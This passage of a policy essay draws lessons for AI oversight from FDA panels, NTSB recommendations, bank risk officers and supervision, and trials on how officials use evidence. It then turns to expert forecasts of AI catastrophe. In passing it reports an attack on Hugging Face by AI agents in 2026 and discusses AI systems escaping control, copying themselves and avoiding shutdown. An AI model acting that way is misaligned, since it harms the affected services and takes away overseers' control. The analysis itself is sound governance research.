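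Who sits on the committee also matters. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the participants at 88 meetings were temporary members. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' majority 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) described ad hoc committees with apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on subjects the administration cares about. If officials choose advisers for their opinions, a high rate of agreement may reflect that choice rather than the advisers' influence.

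### A duty to reply within 90 days

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can on its own initiative send a recommendation to any organisation that it thinks could prevent another accident, but it can't make anyone comply. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none. The reply, which is available to the public, must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses.

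The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. But the NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and it can keep a recommendation open for many years while it waits for action. A rate based on closed cases therefore leaves out some of the hardest ones. Investigators may also avoid recommending changes they expect recipients to reject, much as the British modellers held back on lockdowns.

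The figure also doesn't measure how much the duty to respond contributes. Measuring that would require comparing similar recommendations sent to recipients with and without the duty. The NTSB also writes to airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which don't have to reply under this law, but it asks them for different things, and they have different budgets and legal powers. The 90-day rule is a well-established way to get an answer, but we don't know how often it leads to action that wouldn't have happened anyway.

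After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for equipment that would stop a train automatically when its crew failed to. Congress made such a system compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020. A regulator can fully satisfy a duty to respond without adopting the recommendation, by explaining on time and with reasons why the equipment costs too much. The duty is still useful to an advisory body on AI, because a written refusal gives parliament and journalists something specific to challenge.

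### Chief risk officers and the financial crisis

FDA committees and the NTSB advise from outside the organisation that decides, whereas a bank's chief risk officer works inside it and is responsible for risks across the whole business. The officer's authority over traders can range from substantial to almost none. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure this authority at 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

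They built an index from six pieces of information that they collected by hand, mostly from company filings:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
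- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

Companies have to publish the pay of only their top five executives. When the risk officer wasn't among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

The study combines the six measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation they share. If banks that pay their risk officers well also tend to make them executives, both measures get a large weight, while a measure that varies independently of the others gets a small one. This stops researchers from choosing weights that suit their theory. But the weights depend only on how the measures vary together, so a large weight doesn't mean a feature does more to reduce risk.

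Losses were measured by tail risk, the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days each year, about 12 or 13 days. The name refers to the extreme end of the range of outcomes. Tail risk averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010.

Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) was associated with about 11% less tail risk in those years. If a weaker company's shares fell by 10% on its worst days, a stronger one's would fall by about 8.9%. Companies with higher scores also appeared to hold fewer mortgage-backed securities, the investments at the centre of the crisis, but this relationship largely disappeared after a fuller adjustment for company size.

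### Why careful banks may choose strong risk officers

A cautious board might avoid dangerous loans and also hire a powerful risk officer. The bank would then survive a crisis because of the board's caution, even if the officer had changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this possibility. Banks with large losses during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores in later years, and they didn't strengthen their risk controls more than other banks. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both their lending and how much power they give to a risk officer.

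They tried to remove this effect by comparing each company with itself over time. A company's permanent culture can't explain why its tail risk falls after its score rises. In this comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 13% less tail risk the following year. But a new, more cautious chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

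The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a better test by requiring listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied and with banks just below the thresholds. It found no reduction in risk from either the committee or the officer. One of its methods gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk.

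Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, so someone who looked only at the banks that appointed a risk officer might have credited the officers with the decline.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how much standing a risk officer had, while the later study measured whether a bank had one. All the companies in the earlier sample had some kind of risk officer by 2008, so by then the differences between them came from rank, pay and the board committee. A bank that appoints an officer only because the law requires it can pay that person modestly and ignore them. A good risk officer should also make the most difference in a banking crisis, but the later data include no crisis after the law and end in 2015, the year banks had to comply.

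*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin 2017) describes two ways an inside expert might make things worse. Risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which led them to favour new and complex derivatives. Their presence may also have made trading-desk managers feel less need to police themselves, an effect Dobbin calls "organizational licensing". An AI company that hires a head of safety could have the same problem if its engineers decide that safety is no longer their job.

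### An office move that removed the supervisors

Supervisors pay more attention to banks that already look dangerous, so in most data a simple comparison could suggest that supervision makes banks riskier. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a case in which supervision collapsed for a reason unrelated to the banks.

The banks were savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly lent money for homes. Regional offices supervised them, and the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock. Texans had wanted the office since the 1950s, but politicians from Arkansas had kept it. Their influence had weakened by 1983, when the national board approved a move to Dallas, which had a better airport. The office moved within months and offered its staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in the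 supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them.

Examiners, who checked the thrifts' accounts and reported to Washington, left in smaller numbers. But examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the remaining examinations took only part of a day. Supervision stayed weak for about two years.

Kandrac and Schlusche used a method called difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in this district with the change elsewhere. In an invented example, if risky loans rose from 12% to 18% of assets in the affected district and from 9% to 10% in other districts, the estimated effect would be 6 minus 1, or 5 percentage points. The method assumes that without the move the district would have followed the same trend as the others, as it had in the year before the move.

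The study looked at federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules everywhere. After the supervisors left, the share of risky property investments rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points compared with other districts, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly relative to assets, but only because of permissive accounting. The more solid part of their capital fell by about 1% of assets.

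Kandrac and Schlusche found a similar effect when they left out Texas, whose oil and property boom could otherwise have explained the result, and when they compared only Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little. They also examined commercial banks in the same district, matched to the thrifts by size and type of business. These banks had the same local economy but a different supervisor, and their risky lending didn't increase. The effect also wasn't confined to thrifts that were short of capital and might have been gambling to survive.

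The timing of the end of the supervision gap also fits. In early 1986, other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the extra risk stopped growing when the outside staff arrived. They made more than 500 criminal referrals. By a rough calculation, the gap had led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

This is much stronger evidence of cause than the risk officer index, because neither the thrifts nor their appetite for risk determined which thrifts lost their supervisors. But it is a single episode, and it came soon after Congress had allowed thrifts into kinds of lending that their managers barely knew. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), attributes the effect to the loss of supervision and examination together. Supervisors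 could contact a thrift's directors and make sure they corrected a problem. The experiment therefore supports outside inspection backed by authority, but it doesn't show what inspectors would achieve if they could only advise.

### Closeness and capture among bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators at AI companies with bank examiners, some of whom work full time inside the largest banks. Close contact seems to help examiners notice problems. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied confidential ratings of 2,593 American bank holding companies and found that the ratings contained information that was not public. How much they added depended on examiners' access to soft information, which is knowledge that doesn't appear in accounts. Conference slides in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) likewise report that on-site examinations and proximity make ratings more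 informative.

More attention from supervisors may not hurt a bank much, either. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compares similar banks that receive different amounts of attention. Supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in each region, and a bank may be among the largest in one region when a bank of the same size elsewhere is not. The banks that received more attention had safer loans but didn't grow more slowly or earn less. The Columbia SIPA slides mention a downside for borrowers, however, because earlier intervention at failing banks reduces the supply of credit.

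It is harder to measure whether examiners who notice a problem become reluctant to act on it. The best evidence comes from state-chartered banks, which state and federal regulators take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), found that federal regulators downgraded a bank's rating about twice as often as state regulators. Both examined the same banks, so state regulators were not just seeing healthier ones. States with more lenient regulators also had more bank failures.

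Capture by the local industry explained part of this gap, and differences between the agencies' staff explained another part. This supports the concern that regulators with close local ties become too lenient. But state and federal regulators also differ in other ways, and neither group was necessarily stationed inside the banks, so the comparison doesn't directly test what happens to a resident examiner.

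Some regulators have worried enough about resident examiners to try to move them out of the banks. Thomas Curry, who ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, planned to keep only a few there and move the rest to regional teams that would look for risks shared by several banks. The agency began to reconsider under his successor, a former bank lawyer, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 resident examiners but had moved only a few when that article appeared. A completed move might have let researchers compare examiners' judgements before and after, as they did with the thrifts.

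Rotating examiners is a less drastic protection, because they keep full access to a bank but don't stay long enough to grow too close to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Supervision* that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had policies against capture but didn't fully carry out its reviews of departing examiners' work. In 2024, GAO found that the FDIC didn't require certain case managers to rotate. In 2026, it was still urging the FDIC to consider requiring this, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026).

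Rotation loses some local knowledge, but the growth in risky lending still stopped after outsiders who knew the thrifts only from paperwork arrived in Dallas in 1986. This suggests that a new evaluator embedded at an AI company may be more useful than one who has long been familiar with it, at least when nobody has examined the company properly for two years.

### What voters reward

A well-informed minister may still have little reason to prevent a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with their votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but gained nothing measurable from spending on preparedness.

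They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, a government that spends $10 million on flood defences prevents about $150 million of damage but wins no votes for it, while a government that waits and pays for the clean-up does win votes. Even an adviser close to the minister cannot remove this incentive, but may weaken it a little by explaining publicly what a precaution achieved.

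The $15 figure is less certain than the finding about votes because governments often spend on preparedness after a bad disaster. A county that has just had unusually heavy damage will probably have less in the next few years even without the spending, which could make the spending look more effective than it was. Even if the true return were only a fifth as large, each dollar spent would save $3. The result also concerns elected politicians, whereas the directors of an AI company answer to investors and customers, who may be better or worse than voters at noticing that a disaster was prevented.

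### What carries over to AI

AI companies resemble the banks in some important ways. A bank earns money from a risky loan years before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay, and insurance passes part of the loss to taxpayers. An AI company earns money from an early release, while much of the harm from a cyberattack or a loss of control would fall on other people. Outsiders can't easily check either business without its internal records. The thrift experiment is therefore a reasonable argument for regular outside inspection of AI companies, and the Dodd-Frank results are a reason not to rely on a job title.

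The biggest difference from frontier AI is that these studies rely on many similar decisions with known outcomes. FDA advisers vote after a company has run clinical trials, the NTSB examines the wreckage, and supervisors eventually find out which loans went bad. Warnings about frontier AI are few and differ greatly from one another. If governments acted on 90% of warnings when they had a duty to respond and 80% when they didn't, researchers would need roughly 200 comparable warnings with the duty and 200 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. No AI advisory body has issued nearly that many.

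Advisory bodies could build a useful record on observed dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, by logging every warning, the reply, the action taken and what happened afterwards. For disputed forecasts, such as loss of control over a future system, researchers could count how often companies and ministers followed the advice, but without a set of outcomes they could not work out how often that was the right decision.

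## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence and forecasts

Agencies choose which experts to consult, and banks that are already cautious may choose powerful risk officers, so records of past decisions rarely show how much the experts mattered. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which officials receive evidence or meet a researcher. Any later difference between these officials and the others probably comes from the evidence or the meeting. Researchers have run such experiments with mayors, congressional offices and aid officials, mostly on everyday policies such as collecting taxes and keeping children in school.

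### A tax reminder in Brazil

Brazil has more than 5,000 directly elected mayors, who have considerable power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the national confederation of municipalities, on whether research changes what mayors do. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, typically by about 12%. Another 937 mayors at the convention received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a municipality belonged to phoned its officials and asked whether it sent reminders.

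Only 38% of the invited mayors came. They were younger than the others and more likely to have a degree, so a simple comparison of attendees with non-attendees might have reflected differences between the two groups rather than the effect of the session. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. An invitation raised the use of reminders by roughly 4 percentage points, which implies a rise of about 10 points for mayors who attended, from a base of 32%. The true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

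Tax officials in the invited mayors' municipalities also estimated the effect of reminders more accurately, which suggests that the mayors passed the research on. But the session may have worked simply by bringing the letters to mayors' attention, and a recommendation from the same organisers, without the research, might have worked as well. The policy was also easy to adopt, because a reminder letter costs little, offends few people and brings in money that the mayor can spend.

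### How far officials change their minds

In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs directly. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores locally. The researchers then described a study of a similar programme elsewhere, giving only its location and the number of children in it, and asked how many lottery tickets the official would give up to learn the result. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and the officials offered tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who received the result then guessed again.

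On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way from their first guess towards the study's result, although about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all. They moved about as far whether the result was better or worse than they expected.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly as much as they should have. The study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as the one from Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, someone following the rules of probability would give the Colombian result 10.9 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their own first guess. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. For example, an official who trusted the Jamaican study exactly as much as their own guess would move halfway towards its result. That official should move 92% of the way towards the Colombian result, but a ratio of 1.8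 would mean moving only 64% of the way.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found a similar weakness and a bias towards good news. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme to increase school enrolment. The experimenters then presented imaginary results, choosing at random whether one of them would be two percentage points better or worse than the participant expected. They also varied whether the results had a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none.

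People who received good news moved their estimates 17 percentage points further towards the new result than people who received bad news, in an analysis that left out only extreme answers. In a stricter analysis, which kept only people whose estimates moved between none and all of the way to the new result, the difference was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Participants also paid too little attention to the margins of error, though this result was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six studies of a programme. The reader would expect a gain of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and would be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than it should be.

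The Brazilian experiment found almost no bias towards good news, estimating it at 2 points, compared with Vivalt and Coville's 17. Each figure is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, so the two experiments may not disagree. If the bias is real, an official might discount a report that an AI model is dangerous and put too much faith in a report that a safeguard works.

The policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to new results. The study included too few policymakers to rule out a modest difference, but a government can't assume that an expert adviser will be free of these habits. Changing how advisers present the evidence may help. Participants paid more attention to precision when told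 how many people a study had covered than when shown the equivalent margin of error.

### Linking researchers with Congress

The mayors heard a single presentation, while a trial in the US Congress tested something closer to a working relationship between experts and the people they advise. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, tested a service that introduces researchers to congressional offices. Its staff first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They then put together a team of researchers with the right expertise, trained them and arranged meetings. The researchers could then write briefings, testify or comment on the wording of a bill.

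The trial concerned policy on children and families, and randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either the service or only publicly available research material. Both groups therefore had access to evidence, and the main difference was whether people helped them find and use it.

Over about six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 referred to research. Crowley and colleagues found that 23% more of the offices with the service than of those without it introduced at least one bill that referred to research. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the service seems to have affected what the bills contained rather than whether offices introduced them.

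A reference to research is a weak measure of influence, because a bill that only called for a new study could count, and the trial didn't measure whether any bill became law. In a survey, staff in offices with the service rated research 7% more valuable for understanding an issue, but no more valuable for making specific policy decisions or defending a position. Since the survey had three measures, a difference this strong on at least one of them would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

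The trial also randomised 226 researchers. Those who received only conventional training had less contact with policymakers over time, while those in the service mostly maintained theirs. This matters for advisory bodies that depend on part-time experts, some of whom may stop taking part if nobody seems to use their work, as members of SAGE feared during the pandemic.

The trial's main limitation for designing a warning body is that the researchers helped offices with subjects the offices had already chosen. This is a good way to build a relationship. But warnings often concern subjects an official hasn't asked about and would rather avoid, and the trial doesn't show whether a good relationship helps in those cases.

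### Cities that ran their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve public services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter about an unpaid fine, or sending a reminder with sending nothing. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%. Each city had tested the changes on its own residents, so it should have had no trouble believing the results. Between two and six years after the trials, the researchers asked each city department whether it had adopted the new version.

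In 73 trials, cities randomly chose which residents received which letter. They adopted the new version after 20 of the trials (27%). This follow-up is observational because nobody randomly chose which cities obtained strong results or already sent letters.

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did no better, or did worse | 25% |
| New version did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
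| New version did better by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| City already sent a communication of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City sent the communication for the first time in the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

Researchers, nudge unit staff and others predicted a gap of 11 points between existing and new communications, but the actual gap was 55 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. A city that already sends a bill has staff, a schedule and a budget for it, so it only has to change the wording. When a letter is new, somebody has to decide to send it again after the trial ends, and usually nobody does. The cities that dropped new communications sent nothing in their place. Printing costs can't explain the gap between new and existing communications, because the pattern was similar for emails and other online messages. Differences in how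 well cities are run can't explain it either, because the gap was about as large between trials in the same city. Officials may still have cared more about the subjects they already wrote to residents about, which the study couldn't measure directly.

Once a city had decided to send a letter, strong evidence helped it choose which one. In six trials, a city had tested several new versions and adopted one of them, and in five of the six it chose the most effective. But the evidence had little effect on whether cities sent a letter at all, so they achieved only about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every version that worked.

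This happened despite close contact with experts. The unit's behavioural scientists had designed the letters with the department's own staff, dealt with legal and political objections before the trial, and presented the results to the city's leaders. When staff mentioned the results years later, they remembered them correctly in 14 of 15 cases. In terms of the five steps from knowledge to action, the advice had reached people who could act on it and had little reason to disbelieve it, but it failed because nobody made it a priority or carried it out. City employees said much the same when DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt successful letters. They rated being given priority by decision-makers as more helpful than money, staff or training, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

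The Brazilian data show some signs of the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them and found that the research session had a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending reminders, though they acknowledge that another explanation also fits.

### Probabilities in words and numbers

All these officials were learning about policies that somebody had already tested, whereas a warning usually contains a forecast. Advisers must choose whether to express that forecast in words ("unlikely") or numbers ("one in ten"). Intelligence analysts have often preferred words, partly because they fear that a number makes a guess sound like a measurement and encourages rash decisions.

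*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read verbal ones. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those whose estimates were least accurate.

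This supports giving a minister numbers, provided that the people who produce them have had training and feedback. It is less clear how the numbers would affect the minister's decision. In the invented case of the water utilities, a minister might think it risky to allow the model's release, or risky to delay a major company's product because of a one-in-ten estimate. Interest in further information might lead to a second test within a week, or become an excuse to wait until after the release. The professionals were also answering a survey, so they did not have to pay for a precaution or explain a false alarm.

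### Costly action against an unprecedented risk

The size of the effect in Brazil is probably a poor guide to how officials would respond to warnings of serious harm from AI. A mayor who sends reminder letters can expect more revenue within months and can stop at any time, whereas a government that delays an AI model loses something immediately and may never be able to show what it gained. There are also no earlier trials of such delays to present in a 45-minute session.

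The finding about routines seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns what happens after officials accept the evidence. A reminder letter is about as easy as a policy can be, and cities still abandoned most of the new ones. A precaution that needs new staff, new powers and cooperation between ministries can stall at many more points. The 12% figure may be too pessimistic for a serious warning, since a mayor has little reason to think about a letter on unpaid fines, while a threat to the water supply could get the prime minister's attention. The city employees said they lacked such high-level attention, but a warning may hold it only until the next crisis.

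Advisers can allow for this by attaching a precaution to something an organisation already does. If inspectors visit water utilities every year, the panel in the invented case could ask them to check for the software repair, so the ministry wouldn't need a separate programme. A company that already reviews each model before release could add one more test to the review. The alert levels at Pinatubo gave officials a similar advantage. This approach suits small precautions best, because no company has a routine for stopping the training of its most valuable model.

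Officials' weak response to the precision of evidence may be a bigger problem for AI than for school programmes. The Brazilian officials knew how many children each study had covered, but still put too little weight on differences in sample size. A disputed forecast about loss of control has no sample size. If officials treat warnings based on laboratory tests and forecasts alike, they will give a repeatable test too little weight compared with an expert's guess about a future system. Advisers could reduce this risk by stating the basis for each warning and separating warnings based on observed events from those based on forecasts. This concern about AI is an inference from how officials treated ordinary studies, because none of these experiments asked them to act on a forecast that experts disputed.

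### Embedding and the experiments

None of these experiments assigned an adviser to a leader's office, gave an expert a vote or veto, or put an outside evaluator inside a company. The congressional trial tested contact with legislative offices, and the staff who answered its survey were mostly legislative assistants and aides. The trial modestly supports the idea that regular contact makes officials more interested in research. The follow-up of the city trials suggests that even close cooperation may change little if leaders don't make the advice a priority. An adviser in the leader's office might be able to secure that priority, so embedding advisers there is worth testing.

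A study of businesses listed by DellaVigna and colleagues offers a partial comparison. Consultants introduced 38 standard management practices at 28 textile plants in India, and nine years later the plants were using 46% of them on average. The practices lasted better than most of the cities' new letters, but they were things like quality control and stock-keeping, which a factory needs every day. Managers have no such daily reason to keep up a precaution against a rare disaster.

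If more departments wanted a resident science adviser than a government could supply, the government could run a better test by assigning advisers to them at random. It could then send all of these departments the same security alerts over two years and record how quickly each one acted. Alerts about known software flaws would work well because inspectors can check whether a department has made the repair. With 50 departments with an adviser and 50 without, the trial would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 36% to 64% in the share that made a given repair on time. Sending many alerts would help it detect smaller effects, but the gain would be limited because a department that ignores one alert will probably ignore the next.

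## What changes when the warning is a disputed forecast

In 1985 Colombia's geologists could tell officials that earthquakes like those under Nevado del Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about a quarter of the time. This base rate came from records of many other restless volcanoes. Nobody has a base rate for AI systems escaping human control, because no system has escaped permanently. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are evidence about today's systems, but we can't estimate from them how often more capable ones would escape permanently.

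People who doubt a flood warning can read the river gauge. AI researchers can test a model for particular abilities, but they have no agreed way to measure how close a system is to escaping control. The tests also depend partly on the companies being tested. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the UN panel's finding that safety tools often rely on limited test data disclosed by companies. Qualified people who look at this evidence give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

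Many of these people also have a stake in the answer, because AI companies pay them or because they have built careers on catastrophic risk. That does not make them wrong, but a minister will struggle to find an expert without such a stake. The mud reached Armero five weeks after the geologists finished their map, but some AI forecasts concern the year 2100, so the minister may also wait decades to learn who was right.

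### The evidence dilemma

This worsens the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. A government can act early on weak evidence and risk making bad rules, or wait for strong evidence and risk leaving people exposed. Bengio and colleagues consider the dilemma most severe where scientific understanding is weakest, so their report concentrates on risks from the most capable systems.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term but describes only the danger of waiting, not the danger that early rules may be bad. It argues that policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late to make them". Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies' agreement that the dilemma exists is not independent confirmation.

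The UN panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, by the time a study that takes a year to run and publish comes out, leading systems will be able to complete such tasks three to eight times as long as the systems it tested could. A minister who asks for better evidence may therefore receive it after most people have stopped using the model it describes.

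At Pinatubo, the evidence improved faster than the danger grew. With AI, nobody knows whether strong evidence of a serious danger would arrive years before the harm, a week before it, or after it.

### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

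The experts and superforecasters largely agreed about a moderately large disaster. Asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. (The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below.) The public's answer was 35%. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI led to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improved:

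| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The dispute about catastrophe is therefore partly about the speed of progress. By 2030 people will be able to see who was right about the speed, but not whether 10% was the right figure for the rapid scenario.

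Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts across all questions to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A minister who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the variation, even if that expert was open about being unsure.

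Other surveys are more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. On average, they thought 18 of these risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Yet the median expert in the institute's survey put the chance of the moderately large disaster it described at no more than 25% by 2031.

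The questions explain some of the difference. MIT counted severe harm to privacy or democracy as catastrophic, as well as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 18 risks also overlap, so combining them as if they were independent exaggerates the total. And MIT averaged the answers, which gives a few very worried people more influence than a median does. Still, campaigners for and against strict rules could each quote a respectable survey of experts.

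### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tried to find out whether such people would agree if they talked for long enough. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the exercise, and "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" is the full report.

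The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard weren't why they had changed their estimates.

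Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly. They thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group put the date at 2045. The worried group reasoned that more intelligent species had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

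The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected one of its top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Even when the questions are settled in 2030, it will be unclear how much weight to give accuracy about 2030 as evidence of accuracy about 2100.

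The exercise was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, helped find the worried participants. The exercise does suggest that an advisory panel with both kinds of member is unlikely to agree on a probability by holding more meetings.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

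Officials may not need an agreed probability. They need to know whether the probability is above the decision threshold, the point at which a precaution becomes worth its cost. In the earlier example of La Soufrière, the evacuation prevented all of the harm. An AI precaution will usually prevent only some of it, so the rule becomes:

probability × share of the loss prevented × loss > cost

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the possible loss and the fraction of that loss the precaution would prevent. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a possible 100-unit loss, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

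Two experts who put the probability at 5% and 20% should both support the precaution, because it costs 1 unit and they expect it to save 2.5 and 10 units respectively. If their estimates are 1% and 10%, the expected savings are 0.5 and 5 units, so the first expert should oppose the precaution and the second should support it. Their disagreement matters to the minister only when the threshold, the probability at which the expected savings equal the cost, falls between their estimates.

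Even the two groups from the 2023 exercise would agree on some precautions. The table uses their final medians, 0.12% and 20%, with a loss of 100 units and invented figures for everything else.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Sceptic (0.12%) | Worried expert (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 0.005 | 5% | 0.1% | For | For |
| Outsiders test each model before release | 1 | 50% | 2% | Against | For |
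| All companies stop training larger models | 24 | 80% | 30% | Against | Against |

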